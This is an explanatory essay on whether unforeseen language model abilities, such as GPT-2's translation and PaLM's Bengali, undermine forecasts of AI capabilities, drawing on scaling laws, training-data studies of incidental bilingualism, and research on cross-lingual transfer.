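# Do surprising language model abilities count against forecasting AI capabilities?

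## The argument, and four things a forecast can be about

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 only to make these predictions, but Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it could also translate a little between French and English. Some people conclude from such surprises that extrapolating past progress is an unreliable way to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. Others reply that a forecaster can fail to predict that a model will translate and still be right about how good the models will be overall.

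A forecast of AI capabilities can be about at least four different things, and using the word "capabilities" for all of them obscures much of the disagreement. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers train language models and measure the results.

### Training a model and testing it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In next-token training, which many researchers call pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of human-written text, without needing a list of tasks. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the actual next token would get a higher probability in a similar context.

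Training loss is the average error of these predictions. For a text of n tokens it is

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln p(token n | all earlier tokens)]

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the average; a token to which it gave 1% contributes 4.61. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model was certain of every token, and right. Strictly speaking, error on the training text and error on fresh text are two quantities. But as long as the model does not go over the same text repeatedly, the first is an unbiased estimate of the second, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) note in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and the distinction rarely matters below.

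Most users want a translation, a summary or working code rather than next-token prediction itself. Researchers call these downstream tasks, meaning tasks that they test the model on but that were not its training objective. To test a model that has had only next-token training, the tester has to write text whose natural continuation is the answer. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, gives the example "The translation of 'cat' in French is". A benchmark is a fixed set of such problems with a fixed scoring rule, so that different models' scores can be compared. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from astronomy to professional law, and random guessing scores 25%.

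The chatbots the public uses have also gone through post-training, which is any training after the next-token stage. Without it, a model tends to continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. Developers therefore train the model further on human demonstrations of good answers, or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens behaviours according to ratings.

What a model can do also depends on how it is prompted. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model can become much better at mathematical problems, without further training, if the user tells it to think step by step. A capability is therefore what a model can do on a kind of task under stated conditions of prompting and scoring, and a forecasting question that omits them has no definite answer.

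### The scaling law for training loss

Training loss has one property that downstream scores mostly lack. It falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model and give it more text. A formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe this as still the most widely used form.

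Each term stands for a different source of prediction error. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will pick next. Hoffmann and colleagues identify this minimum with the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the penalty for a finite network, since even the best setting of N parameters only approximates the perfect predictor. B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, because the model sees a limited sample of text and takes a limited number of steps towards its best setting. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the two penalties shrink as N and D grow.

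The constants have a slightly awkward history. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that these constants fit them badly. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 did much of the damage. The rest came from the fitting program, which had stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team confirmed. The refitted law is

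L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Two real models make a good example, because they cost about the same to train. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens. Its Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is roughly 6 × N × D, which comes to 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Putting both into the refitted law, with an imaginary third model ten times Chinchilla's size and trained on ten times its text, gives these values:

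| Model | N | D | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Chinchilla's smaller size adds more to its loss, but its training data adds a good deal less, so its total loss is lower. A loss of 1.97 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 14% (a geometric mean, e^−1.97). A perfect predictor would give it about 16%. The whole range left for improvement therefore looks tiny on this scale, and a hundredfold increase in compute, from the second row to the third, lowers the loss by only 0.09. The table shows four decimals so that the terms add up to the totals, not because the estimates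 are that precise. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E alone, though E is the same in all three rows and cancels when they are compared.

### Four targets

A forecast of **training loss** predicts the loss of a model of a given size trained on a given amount of text. It succeeds if the finished model's loss is within a margin the forecaster set beforehand. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4 by fitting a trend to small models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources. Bowman calls the extrapolated result accurate.

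Small errors in predicted loss can correspond to large differences in compute. By the refitted law, an error of 0.03 at Chinchilla's scale, less than 2% of the loss, corresponds to about a threefold difference in compute. The data also may not be enough to determine which curve is right. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fit them at least as well as the curve from the standard fitting procedure. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. At that scale, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A single predicted number can therefore be accurate partly by luck, and a forecast that gives a range is easier to judge.

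A loss forecast can also lead to bad advice. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues inferred from their scaling law that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and trained Chinchilla to demonstrate this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied their analysis in several ways and confirmed the equal-growth rule.

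An **average over many tasks** is closer to what people mean by how good a model is. The forecaster has to fix the list of tasks in advance, because otherwise it would be too easy to drop the ones that don't fit the forecast. The forecast succeeds if the average is near the predicted value, even if half the tasks score above their expected values and half below. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a law that predicts average downstream performance from training loss, and left the prediction of individual tasks to future work.

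One model can score higher than another on a benchmark overall but lower in some subjects. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher, in line with its lower loss. It scored higher in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two, and lower in four, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic (33.3% against 35.7%). A forecast of higher scores based on Chinchilla's lower loss would have been right about the average but wrong about college mathematics.

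The last kind of forecast is about the **score on one named task**. It succeeds only if the score lands within the stated margin, or if the model passes a stated level at the given scale or date. Errors can't cancel out across tasks, as they can in an average. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and judged that only 18 improved along a smooth, predictable line.

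Specifying the testing conditions matters even more for this kind of forecast than for the others. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, Lourie and colleagues found a clean trend in one research group's results and an up-and-down pattern in another's. The two groups had trained models on some of the same text, but their setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

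Finally, a forecast can be about **abilities nobody has yet thought to test**. It would list the new kinds of things the next model will be able to do. It succeeds if the list includes the abilities people later discover and is not so long that it could hardly miss. It fails if someone discovers an important ability that is not on the list. Few people attempt such forecasts, and it is hard to see how a fitted curve could supply one, since fitting a curve requires test scores. CSET's explainer likewise points out that people cannot predict a capability they have not thought to measure.

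GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is the standard example. Its developers appear to have learned only after training it that it could pick up a practical task from a handful of examples in the prompt. Bowman recounts that it took several months after its broad public release for people to discover that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning. Ganguli and colleagues add that a test can reveal an ability only if someone supplies the input that brings it out, so the list of abilities can keep growing after a model is in use. An ability joins the list once someone writes a test for it. Translation had benchmarks long before GPT-2, so the uncertainty was about how well a model would score. For GPT-3's developers, picking up tasks from a few examples was closer to an ability that wasn't on the list.

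Knowing the loss exactly would not remove the differences between these targets. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same capabilities, whatever their size or design. But they add that those capabilities may still be hard to know in advance.

Each of the four kinds of forecast can be made for a given scale or for a given year. A forecast for a given scale predicts what a model of a certain size, trained on a certain amount of text, will be like. A forecast for a given year also requires a guess about how much companies will spend and what new methods they will find, so it can fail because the spending guess was wrong, even if the prediction for a given scale was sound. None of the four kinds covers how a model's use affects the world outside the test, which CSET's explainer suggests may be harder to predict than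 benchmark scores.

### The argument and the reply

The argument against forecasting, in its bare form, runs as follows.

1. Next-token training has given models abilities that their developers did not set as goals and in several cases did not foresee.
2. The curves that researchers had fitted to earlier, smaller models did not show which abilities would appear, or when.
3. Developers still train larger models in much the same way, so more unforeseen abilities are likely.
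4. A method that missed important abilities in the past, for reasons that still hold, is not a reliable guide to the future.
5. Therefore extrapolating trends is not a reliable way to forecast AI capabilities.

And the reply:

1. A forecast of a total or an average makes no claim about each of its parts.
2. An unforeseen ability therefore counts directly only against forecasts about that ability.
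3. Large surprises on single tasks can coexist with small errors in the average, because the tasks do not all deviate in the same direction.
4. Training loss, and more loosely the average over many tasks, kept improving along fitted curves while the surprising abilities appeared.
5. Therefore surprise at particular abilities does not show that AI capabilities are unpredictable in aggregate.

The first three premises of the argument are about single abilities, some that already had a test and some that nobody had listed. The premises of the reply are about training loss and averages. All of these premises are compatible, and much of the literature accepts them together. Ganguli and colleagues describe large models as combining predictable loss with unpredictable specific capabilities, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) speaks of "high-level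 predictability and low-level unpredictability". *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that overall performance can be extrapolated from smaller models, while particular abilities, according to the researchers who called them emergent, cannot.

The conflict arises in the conclusions, when "AI capabilities" in the argument expands to cover all four targets. To apply to the average, the argument needs a further premise, either that unforeseen abilities tend to push the average off its curve or that whatever hid them from forecasters also hides changes in the trend. The reply can overreach too. Going from a well-predicted average to a claim that models will or will not be able to do a particular dangerous task by a certain year requires the premise that ability at that task follows the average closely enough to support the claim.

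## How next-token training produces translation

Translation was one of the first abilities to surprise a language model's developers, and researchers have since traced much of it to its source. It is therefore a good case for checking the argument's premises about unforeseen abilities.

### From predicting text to translating it

Some web pages in GPT-2's training text contain a French phrase close to its English translation, and Radford and colleagues print several examples. On one page, a speaker dislikes the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" Another page follows "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" with the words "translated to English" and then "Patented without government warranty".

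Suppose a model has read the second page as far as "Patented" and has to predict the next token. A model that has learned only English would spread its probability over many continuations, such as "in" or "by", and might give "without" 1%. A model that also links "sans" to "without" might give it 50%. With these invented probabilities, the token adds 4.61 to the first model's total error and 0.69 to the second's. Being able to translate lowers the loss on this page, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

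A model could also lower its loss by memorising this one page. But "sans" appears near "without" on other pages too, in other phrases, and a parameter change that links the two words helps on all of them. With enough such pages, learning links between words, and then between constructions, should lower the loss more than memorising each page separately.

Radford and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of probabilities. A system for a single task, such as translating English into French, has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each possible French sentence given the English one. A system for many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the right output for a given English sentence depends on whether the user wants a translation or, say, a summary. People can specify tasks in words, so the task, the input and the output can all be parts of one piece of text,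 for example "translate to French", then an English sentence, then the French one. A model's total error on that text splits into three parts:

−ln p(task) − ln p(input | task) − ln p(output | task, input)

The last part is the error that developers minimise when they train a dedicated translation system on pairs of sentences. A model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. But we can't infer from this how close a real model will get to perfect prediction. In Radford and colleagues' preliminary experiments with texts laid out like this, large enough models learned to do several tasks, but much more slowly than models with explicit supervision.

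Ordinary web pages rarely label the task so clearly. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to infer the task from the surrounding text anyway, because doing so improves its predictions. For example, people online often write "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) before a short version of a long post. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 continued with something like a summary. Its average overlap with the reference summaries was 21.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 15.0 without the hint. The model had inferred the task but wasn't very good at it, since picking three sentences of the article at random scored 21.0.

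### GPT-2 and ten megabytes of French

OpenAI built GPT-2's training text by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and that other users had rated well enough. The result was slightly over 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. The team removed pages that were not in English. When it later ran a language detector on the remaining text, it found only about 10 megabytes of French, which is 0.025% of the total, or very roughly 1.6 million words.

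To test translation into French, the researchers filled the prompt with pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", and ended it with a new English sentence and an equals sign. They took the first sentence that GPT-2 then produced as its translation, and scored it with BLEU, a measure that dates from 2002 and compares a machine's translation with one by a human. The formula is

BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

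where p1 is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human translation, p2 the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. Repeating a correct word earns nothing extra. The brevity penalty equals 1 unless the machine's output is shorter than the human's, in which case it is smaller.

Suppose the human wrote "the minister will travel to Lyon on Tuesday" and the machine wrote "the minister will go to Lyon on Tuesday". Seven of the machine's eight words match, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.0625, and its fourth root is 0.5, so the BLEU score is 50 out of 100. (Testers normally pool the counts over a whole test set instead of scoring single sentences.) A good translation loses half the points because of one synonym, so a BLEU score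 is not the percentage of a translation that is correct. Output with many correct words but few correct sequences gets a score close to zero.

GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list that earlier researchers had derived automatically. From French into English it scored 11.5. This was better than several unsupervised translation systems from 2017, which learn from separate bodies of text in the two languages without any paired sentences, but the best such system at the time reached 33.5. Those systems also had about 500 times as much French to learn from. The difference between GPT-2's two scores makes sense, because it could translate into English by recognising some of the French words and relying on its very good model of English for the rest, whereas translating into French required it to write in a language it had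 hardly seen.

Radford and colleagues wrote that this performance "was surprising to us", since they had removed the non-English pages. The surprise was fairly narrow, because they had chosen translation as a test and had hypothesized that models would learn tasks that the text demonstrates. They also credit Liu and colleagues (2018), who had trained a model to write Wikipedia articles and noticed that it had learned to translate names between languages. Radford and colleagues did not expect the French left over after filtering to be enough for a measurable score, so in the terms of the previous section, they failed to predict the score on a named task.

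### Foreign languages in English text

Text collections treated as English often contain a good deal of text in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over every line of five collections that developers had used to train "English" models, and over part of a sixth. They estimated that the collections contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of non-English text. This was less than 1% of the text, but the collections were very large. Even C4, a web collection whose makers had used a classifier to filter out other languages, contained some.

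One of the six was OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. For each collection, Blevins and Zettlemoyer read a random sample of 200 lines that the classifier had marked as non-English. In the OpenWebText sample, 175 lines were entirely in another language, four mixed English with another language, two contained a translation, and one was English with a foreign name in it. The other 18 were classifier mistakes. OpenWebText therefore contained some translations that a model could learn from, though they were a small share of the sample.

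They then tested whether the leaked text made a difference by measuring how well nominally English models could label words as nouns, verbs and so on in more than 50 languages. For RoBERTa, a model whose training text was 0.78% non-English, accuracy in a language correlated with the amount of training text in that language (the rank correlation was 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger). The language's similarity to English mattered less. For another model, T5, the correlation was only 0.13. The researchers attributed this partly to T5's vocabulary, which could not represent some non-Latin scripts.

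This is good but indirect evidence that the leaked text matters. Labelling nouns is very different from translating, and a correlation across languages could have other causes. A direct test would be to retrain the models on English-only text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer point out that this is nearly impossible, because classifiers make mistakes and no one can check that much text by hand.

### The translations in PaLM's training text

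Researchers with access to the training text of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, could count the translations in that text. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) coined the phrase "incidental bilingualism" for text in two languages that enters training data unintentionally. They divided PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training text into instances, each a document or a piece of one.

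The researchers searched the training data in two steps. First, a program tagged the language of each word and marked an instance as bilingual if it contained a run of words in English and another in one of 44 other languages. A second program then turned each sentence in the bilingual instances into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and looked for English and foreign sentences whose numbers were close together. They found that 1.4% of all instances were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair of sentences. There were over 30 million pairs in total, covering all 44 languages.

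Most bilingual text is not translation. Of 100 English–French instances the researchers read, 20 contained translations and another 20 had passages related in meaning, such as a quotation and an English discussion of it. In 55, the content in the two languages was unrelated: separate material on one page, references to foreign titles, or people switching languages in a conversation. The other five were errors. To check that the translation pairs they had found were usable, the researchers trained ordinary translation systems from scratch on about 3.3 million English–French pairs. These systems reached 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

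The most useful finding for a forecaster is that the number of instances in a language by itself predicts how many contain translations between it and English, with a correlation of 0.938. In French, PaLM's text has one instance with a translation for every 57 purely French ones. Applying that ratio to the 826,933 purely Bengali instances gives an estimate of about 14,500 with translations, and the actual count is 16,138. But for Serbian the same ratio gives 142,000, about eight times the actual number. Still, anyone who knew roughly how much text in each language a model would be trained on could have inferred that the text would include translations, and roughly how many.

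By the same counts, translation lowers the training loss too little for anyone to have noticed it there. Suppose the second sentence in each of the 30 million pairs has 30 tokens, and that being able to translate lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 2 units. Those 900 million tokens are 0.12% of the 780 billion in the whole text, so the average loss falls by about 0.002. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues gave for a single constant in the scaling law is more than ten times as large. A forecast of training loss could therefore be almost exactly right and contain no information about translation.

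### Removing the translations

Counting translations in the data does not show that the model learned from them, so Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM from scratch on different mixtures of text. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 105 billion tokens. The first mixture had the same proportions of languages as PaLM's. In the second, the researchers replaced the examples containing translations, only 0.5% of the total, with bilingual text that had no translations. In the third, they also removed the rest of the bilingual text, and in the fourth, they removed everything that was not English.

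The scores below are BLEU into English, averaged over French, German, Spanish and Italian. The prompts contained either no example translations or five.

| Training text | 1 billion, no examples | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
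| English only | 1.1 | – | 17.3 | – |

(The five-example scores that the paper gives for English-only training are the same as those in the row above for every language, which looks like a copying mistake, so the table omits them.)

Without the translations in its training data, the smaller model's score fell by more than half, or 7.4 points, when the prompt had no examples. The larger model's score fell by 1.8 points without examples and 3.0 with five. It could translate from French, German, Spanish and Italian almost as well after seeing hardly any text that paired those languages with English.

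More surprisingly, the last row shows that the 8-billion-parameter model trained on English alone still scored 17.3, well above GPT-2's result, though on a different test. This worked only for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some French and German had certainly got through the filters, as had happened with GPT-2, and the languages share many words and names with English. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using such sparse or weak signals.

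Later experiments also found that translations help models learn to translate much more than other mixed-language text does. In the more detailed study, *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing all bilingual documents from the training data lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with translations, 10–17% of the bilingual material, raised it to 20.2, while restoring only text in which people switch between languages, 72% of the material, raised it to 12.4.

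The order of the training text can matter as much as its contents. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) describes a model that saw a large set of English–Chinese translations at the start of its training and none afterwards. It learned to translate, then lost the ability completely after the translations ran out. Web text avoids this problem because its incidental translations are scattered throughout. The same study found that models trained without deliberately added translations were more likely to translate a word correctly if it had happened to appear near its translation in the training text.

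The prompt matters too, because it has to convey the task. Briakou and colleagues found that translations in PaLM's training text were often labelled with the language's own name for itself, "Français:" rather than "French:". Using such labels in the prompt improved PaLM's translations out of English by 14 points on average on chrF, a measure similar to BLEU that counts matching sequences of characters. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often. It used the wrong language almost a third of the time with English labels, but only 3% of the time with native ones. When the prompt included five example translations, the labels made no difference. PaLM's apparent weakness at translation was therefore partly a failure to infer the task, and a forecaster who had tested it only with English labels would have underestimated it.

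### The claim that a model taught itself Bengali

The best-known story about a surprising language ability comes from an interview with Google executives on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 16 April 2023. According to The Daily Beast, the correspondent Scott Pelley said that a Google program had "adapted on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Quartz reported that James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after a little prompting it could "translate all of Bengali". CBS later confirmed that the program was PaLM.

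Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had earlier co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that Google's own paper listed Bengali among PaLM's training languages. BuzzFeed News gave the share as 0.026%. That sounds like almost nothing, but

0.00026 × 780 billion tokens = about 203 million tokens.

The Daily Beast reported roughly 194 million tokens in the Bengali alphabet, which is close enough to the earlier figure, given that the earlier one is for the Bengali language rather than the script. French made up nearly the same share of GPT-2's training text as Bengali did of PaLM's. But PaLM's text was so much larger that it contained tens of times more Bengali than GPT-2's contained French.

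Google said it had never claimed otherwise. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including Bengali, and that Google had not trained it to translate or to answer questions. This claim is much weaker than the one made on television. It is true in the sense that translation was not the training objective, but it leaves open whether the model had seen translations.

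A year earlier, Pichai (2022), Google's chief executive, had told the company's developer conference that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, later counted 43,046 such pairs in its training text. Their search program will have misidentified some pairs and missed others, but the true number is very unlikely to be zero. Pichai may well have meant that nobody included any on purpose.

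Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to a different part of the claim, asking what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues' results partly answer her questions, for sentences from Wikipedia. PaLM scored 30.8 BLEU from Bengali into English without examples and 35.4 with five, compared with 44.9 and 47.2 from French. When translating into Bengali without examples and with the usual English labels, it produced Bengali only two-thirds of the time, but five examples fixed that. So PaLM translated Bengali usefully well, though somewhat worse than French.

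The pairs may not fully explain that score, because a conventional translation system trained from scratch on 43,046 pairs would normally be very poor. PaLM also had about 200 million tokens of Bengali to learn the language from, and it had learned to translate between English and dozens of other languages. In Pichai's demonstration, it also answered, in Bengali, a question about pizza toppings in New York, a subject he thought was unlikely to be covered much in Bengali text. Explaining how knowledge and skills, including the skill of following instructions, move between languages in this way requires examining the representations that languages share inside a model.

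### What the training text leaves unexplained

The training text explains much of this ability. It contained demonstrations of translation, in amounts that anyone with access could have estimated, and removing them made small models much worse at translating. But the text doesn't explain why one model translates competently while another trained on the same mixture is hopeless at it. The table below gives average BLEU scores for translation into English, with five examples in the prompt, for the two small models and for PaLM itself. It groups the 44 languages by how much text PaLM's data contained in each.

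| Languages | 1 billion | 8 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most text (4 languages) | 14.8 | 30.4 | 40.6 |
| Medium (11) | 5.7 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Least text (29, including Bengali) | 0.8 | 6.6 | 35.4 |

All the test sentences are translations of the same English ones, so the rows are fairly comparable. PaLM also trained on over seven times as much text as the two small models, so the last column reflects more than model size. The gap between the languages with the most text and those with the least is 14 points in the smallest model, 24 in the next, and five in PaLM. Someone who saw only the first two columns could have concluded that languages like Bengali were falling further behind.

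For Bengali, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 with five examples and PaLM scored 35.4. A forecaster who had counted the Bengali translations in advance would have known that translation from Bengali was a possibility worth testing, but could not have told from the count alone whether to expect a score nearer 0.3 or 35.

Researchers also know less about what happens inside the model than about its training data. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) describes incidental bilingualism as the prevailing explanation for the ability to translate, but notes that experiments on training data are prohibitively expensive at large scale. It instead looks for features inside trained models that trigger translation.

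### Machine translation in 2026

When GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU, dedicated translation systems were far ahead of language models. Language models have since overtaken them. The main yearly comparison is a competition at the machine translation conference WMT, in which people judge the output. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) summarises the 2025 round, which covered 16 languages and several kinds of text, including literature and speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 had the most wins. Dedicated services such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task.

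The 2026 round added languages such as Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh, according to WMT (2026). Some competitors now concentrate on how to use a language model rather than how to train one to translate. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in all 23 translation directions. It repeatedly prompts a language model to refine its last translation, which produces a series of candidates. Other language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one that wins most often becomes the entry. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes another WMT competition, in which entrants shrink general-purpose language models so that they can translate with less memory and delay.

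Developers now also add translations to the training text deliberately. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes a model for Southeast Asian languages that its developers trained further on a collection of English sentences paired with their translations. When they kept the English sentences but replaced the translations with unrelated text in the same languages, the model's score for translating out of English fell from 31.1 to 22.0, and its score for translating into English fell from 38.0 to 23.2.

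## How a skill learned in one language carries over to others

GPT-2 could learn to translate from the translations in its training text. In 2022 OpenAI reported that versions of GPT-3 it had trained to follow instructions, almost entirely in English, sometimes followed instructions in other languages too. These models had far fewer examples of that ability to learn from than GPT-2 had of translation. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when a model uses in one language a skill that it learned mainly from data in another.

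### InstructGPT and Jan Leike's question

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made these models, known as InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to many of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. The contractors also ranked different answers to the same prompt, using a set of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Most of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's commercial service, and over 96% of the data was English.

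On these mostly English prompts, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The evidence for other languages was much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models informally and reported that InstructGPT "sometimes follows instructions in different languages", without saying how often. It could also summarise computer code and answer questions about it, another kind of request that was rare in the tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models had generalised the notion of following instructions.

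Jan Leike, who co-led the project, later wrote on Twitter that OpenAI still didn't know why this happened, and that he wished someone would figure it out. The non-English text in GPT-3's training data largely explains why it could use other languages at all. That leaves the question of why training on English instructions changed how the model responded to instructions in other languages.

In an online discussion, several people replied that they would have expected the skill to carry over. One argued that following instructions is a single natural task, whatever the language, so a model that learns it in English should do it in any language it already knows. In 2021 this would have been a real and bold prediction, because it implies that the skill carries over about as well as the model's command of each language allows. But it would have left open which language the model answers in, because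 English-only training data fits "answer in the user's language" and "answer in English" equally well.

Another person suggested that the model processes different languages partly with the same internal mechanisms, and that tuning mostly changes the shared part. This explanation makes more specific predictions. The same content should produce the same internal activity in different languages, and models with more overlap should show more transfer. Researchers should also be able to change the language of an answer without changing its content. Someone else asked whether anyone had established that tuning acts mainly on the shared part.

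A third person pointed out that language models had done similar things before. That would have justified predicting some transfer, but not how much transfer to expect. The person who called the result natural also wondered whether that view was hindsight bias, and whether they would have found an equally good explanation for the opposite result.

### How tuning in one language can change behaviour in another

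A language model consists of layers. Each layer turns every token into a new list of numbers, called its representation, which the next layer takes as input. Suppose "Write a poem about rain" has the representation (2, 1, 0) and its French translation has (2, 0, 1), where the first number encodes the request for a poem, the second marks the text as English, and the third marks it as French. A later layer multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more likely the model is to write a poem instead of, for example, a list of further requests.

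Training on the English prompt raises its total by adding a small multiple r of the English representation to the weights. The totals then change as follows:

change for the English prompt = r × (2×2 + 1×1 + 0×0) = 5r

change for the French prompt = r × (2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1) = 4r

The French prompt gets 80% of the improvement without any French examples. If its representation had been (0, 0, 2), which doesn't overlap with the English one, it would have got none. Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and tuning changes many layers at once, but a change made for English still affects French to the extent that their representations overlap.

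Researchers had seen such transfer well before InstructGPT. Google's multilingual BERT, from 2018, had learned to fill in missing words in about a hundred languages. When researchers tuned it on a task in one language, it could often do the task in others, which Wu and Dredze called "surprising" in the title of their 2019 paper. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) lists the explanations that researchers proposed for shared representations, including word pieces that several languages have in common, similar statistics across languages, and the use of the same parameters for all languages. Someone who knew this work in 2021 could reasonably have predicted that instruction following would carry over to some extent.

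A model may not need much text in a new language before it starts sharing representations between that language and one it already knows. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, trained a small model on only Dutch for the first half of its training, then on equal amounts of Dutch and English. They then used a test from psychology, based on the finding that people who have just read "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer" are more likely to reuse its structure than to switch to that of "the chef gives the swimmer a hat". If a model represents this grammar in a way that both languages share, a Dutch sentence with one structure should make the matching English structure more probable.

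The effect became statistically significant after 120 steps of mixed training, when the model had seen 983,040 English tokens. GPT-2's training text contained more leftover French than that. However, Dutch and English are closely related, and a shared sentence structure is much simpler than a shared ability to follow instructions.

### Shared features inside large models

Interpretability researchers have looked for the overlap inside models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. They activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the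 language of the question.

The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If this overlap causes skills to transfer between languages, larger models should transfer them better. But the researchers warned that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and can introduce artefacts.

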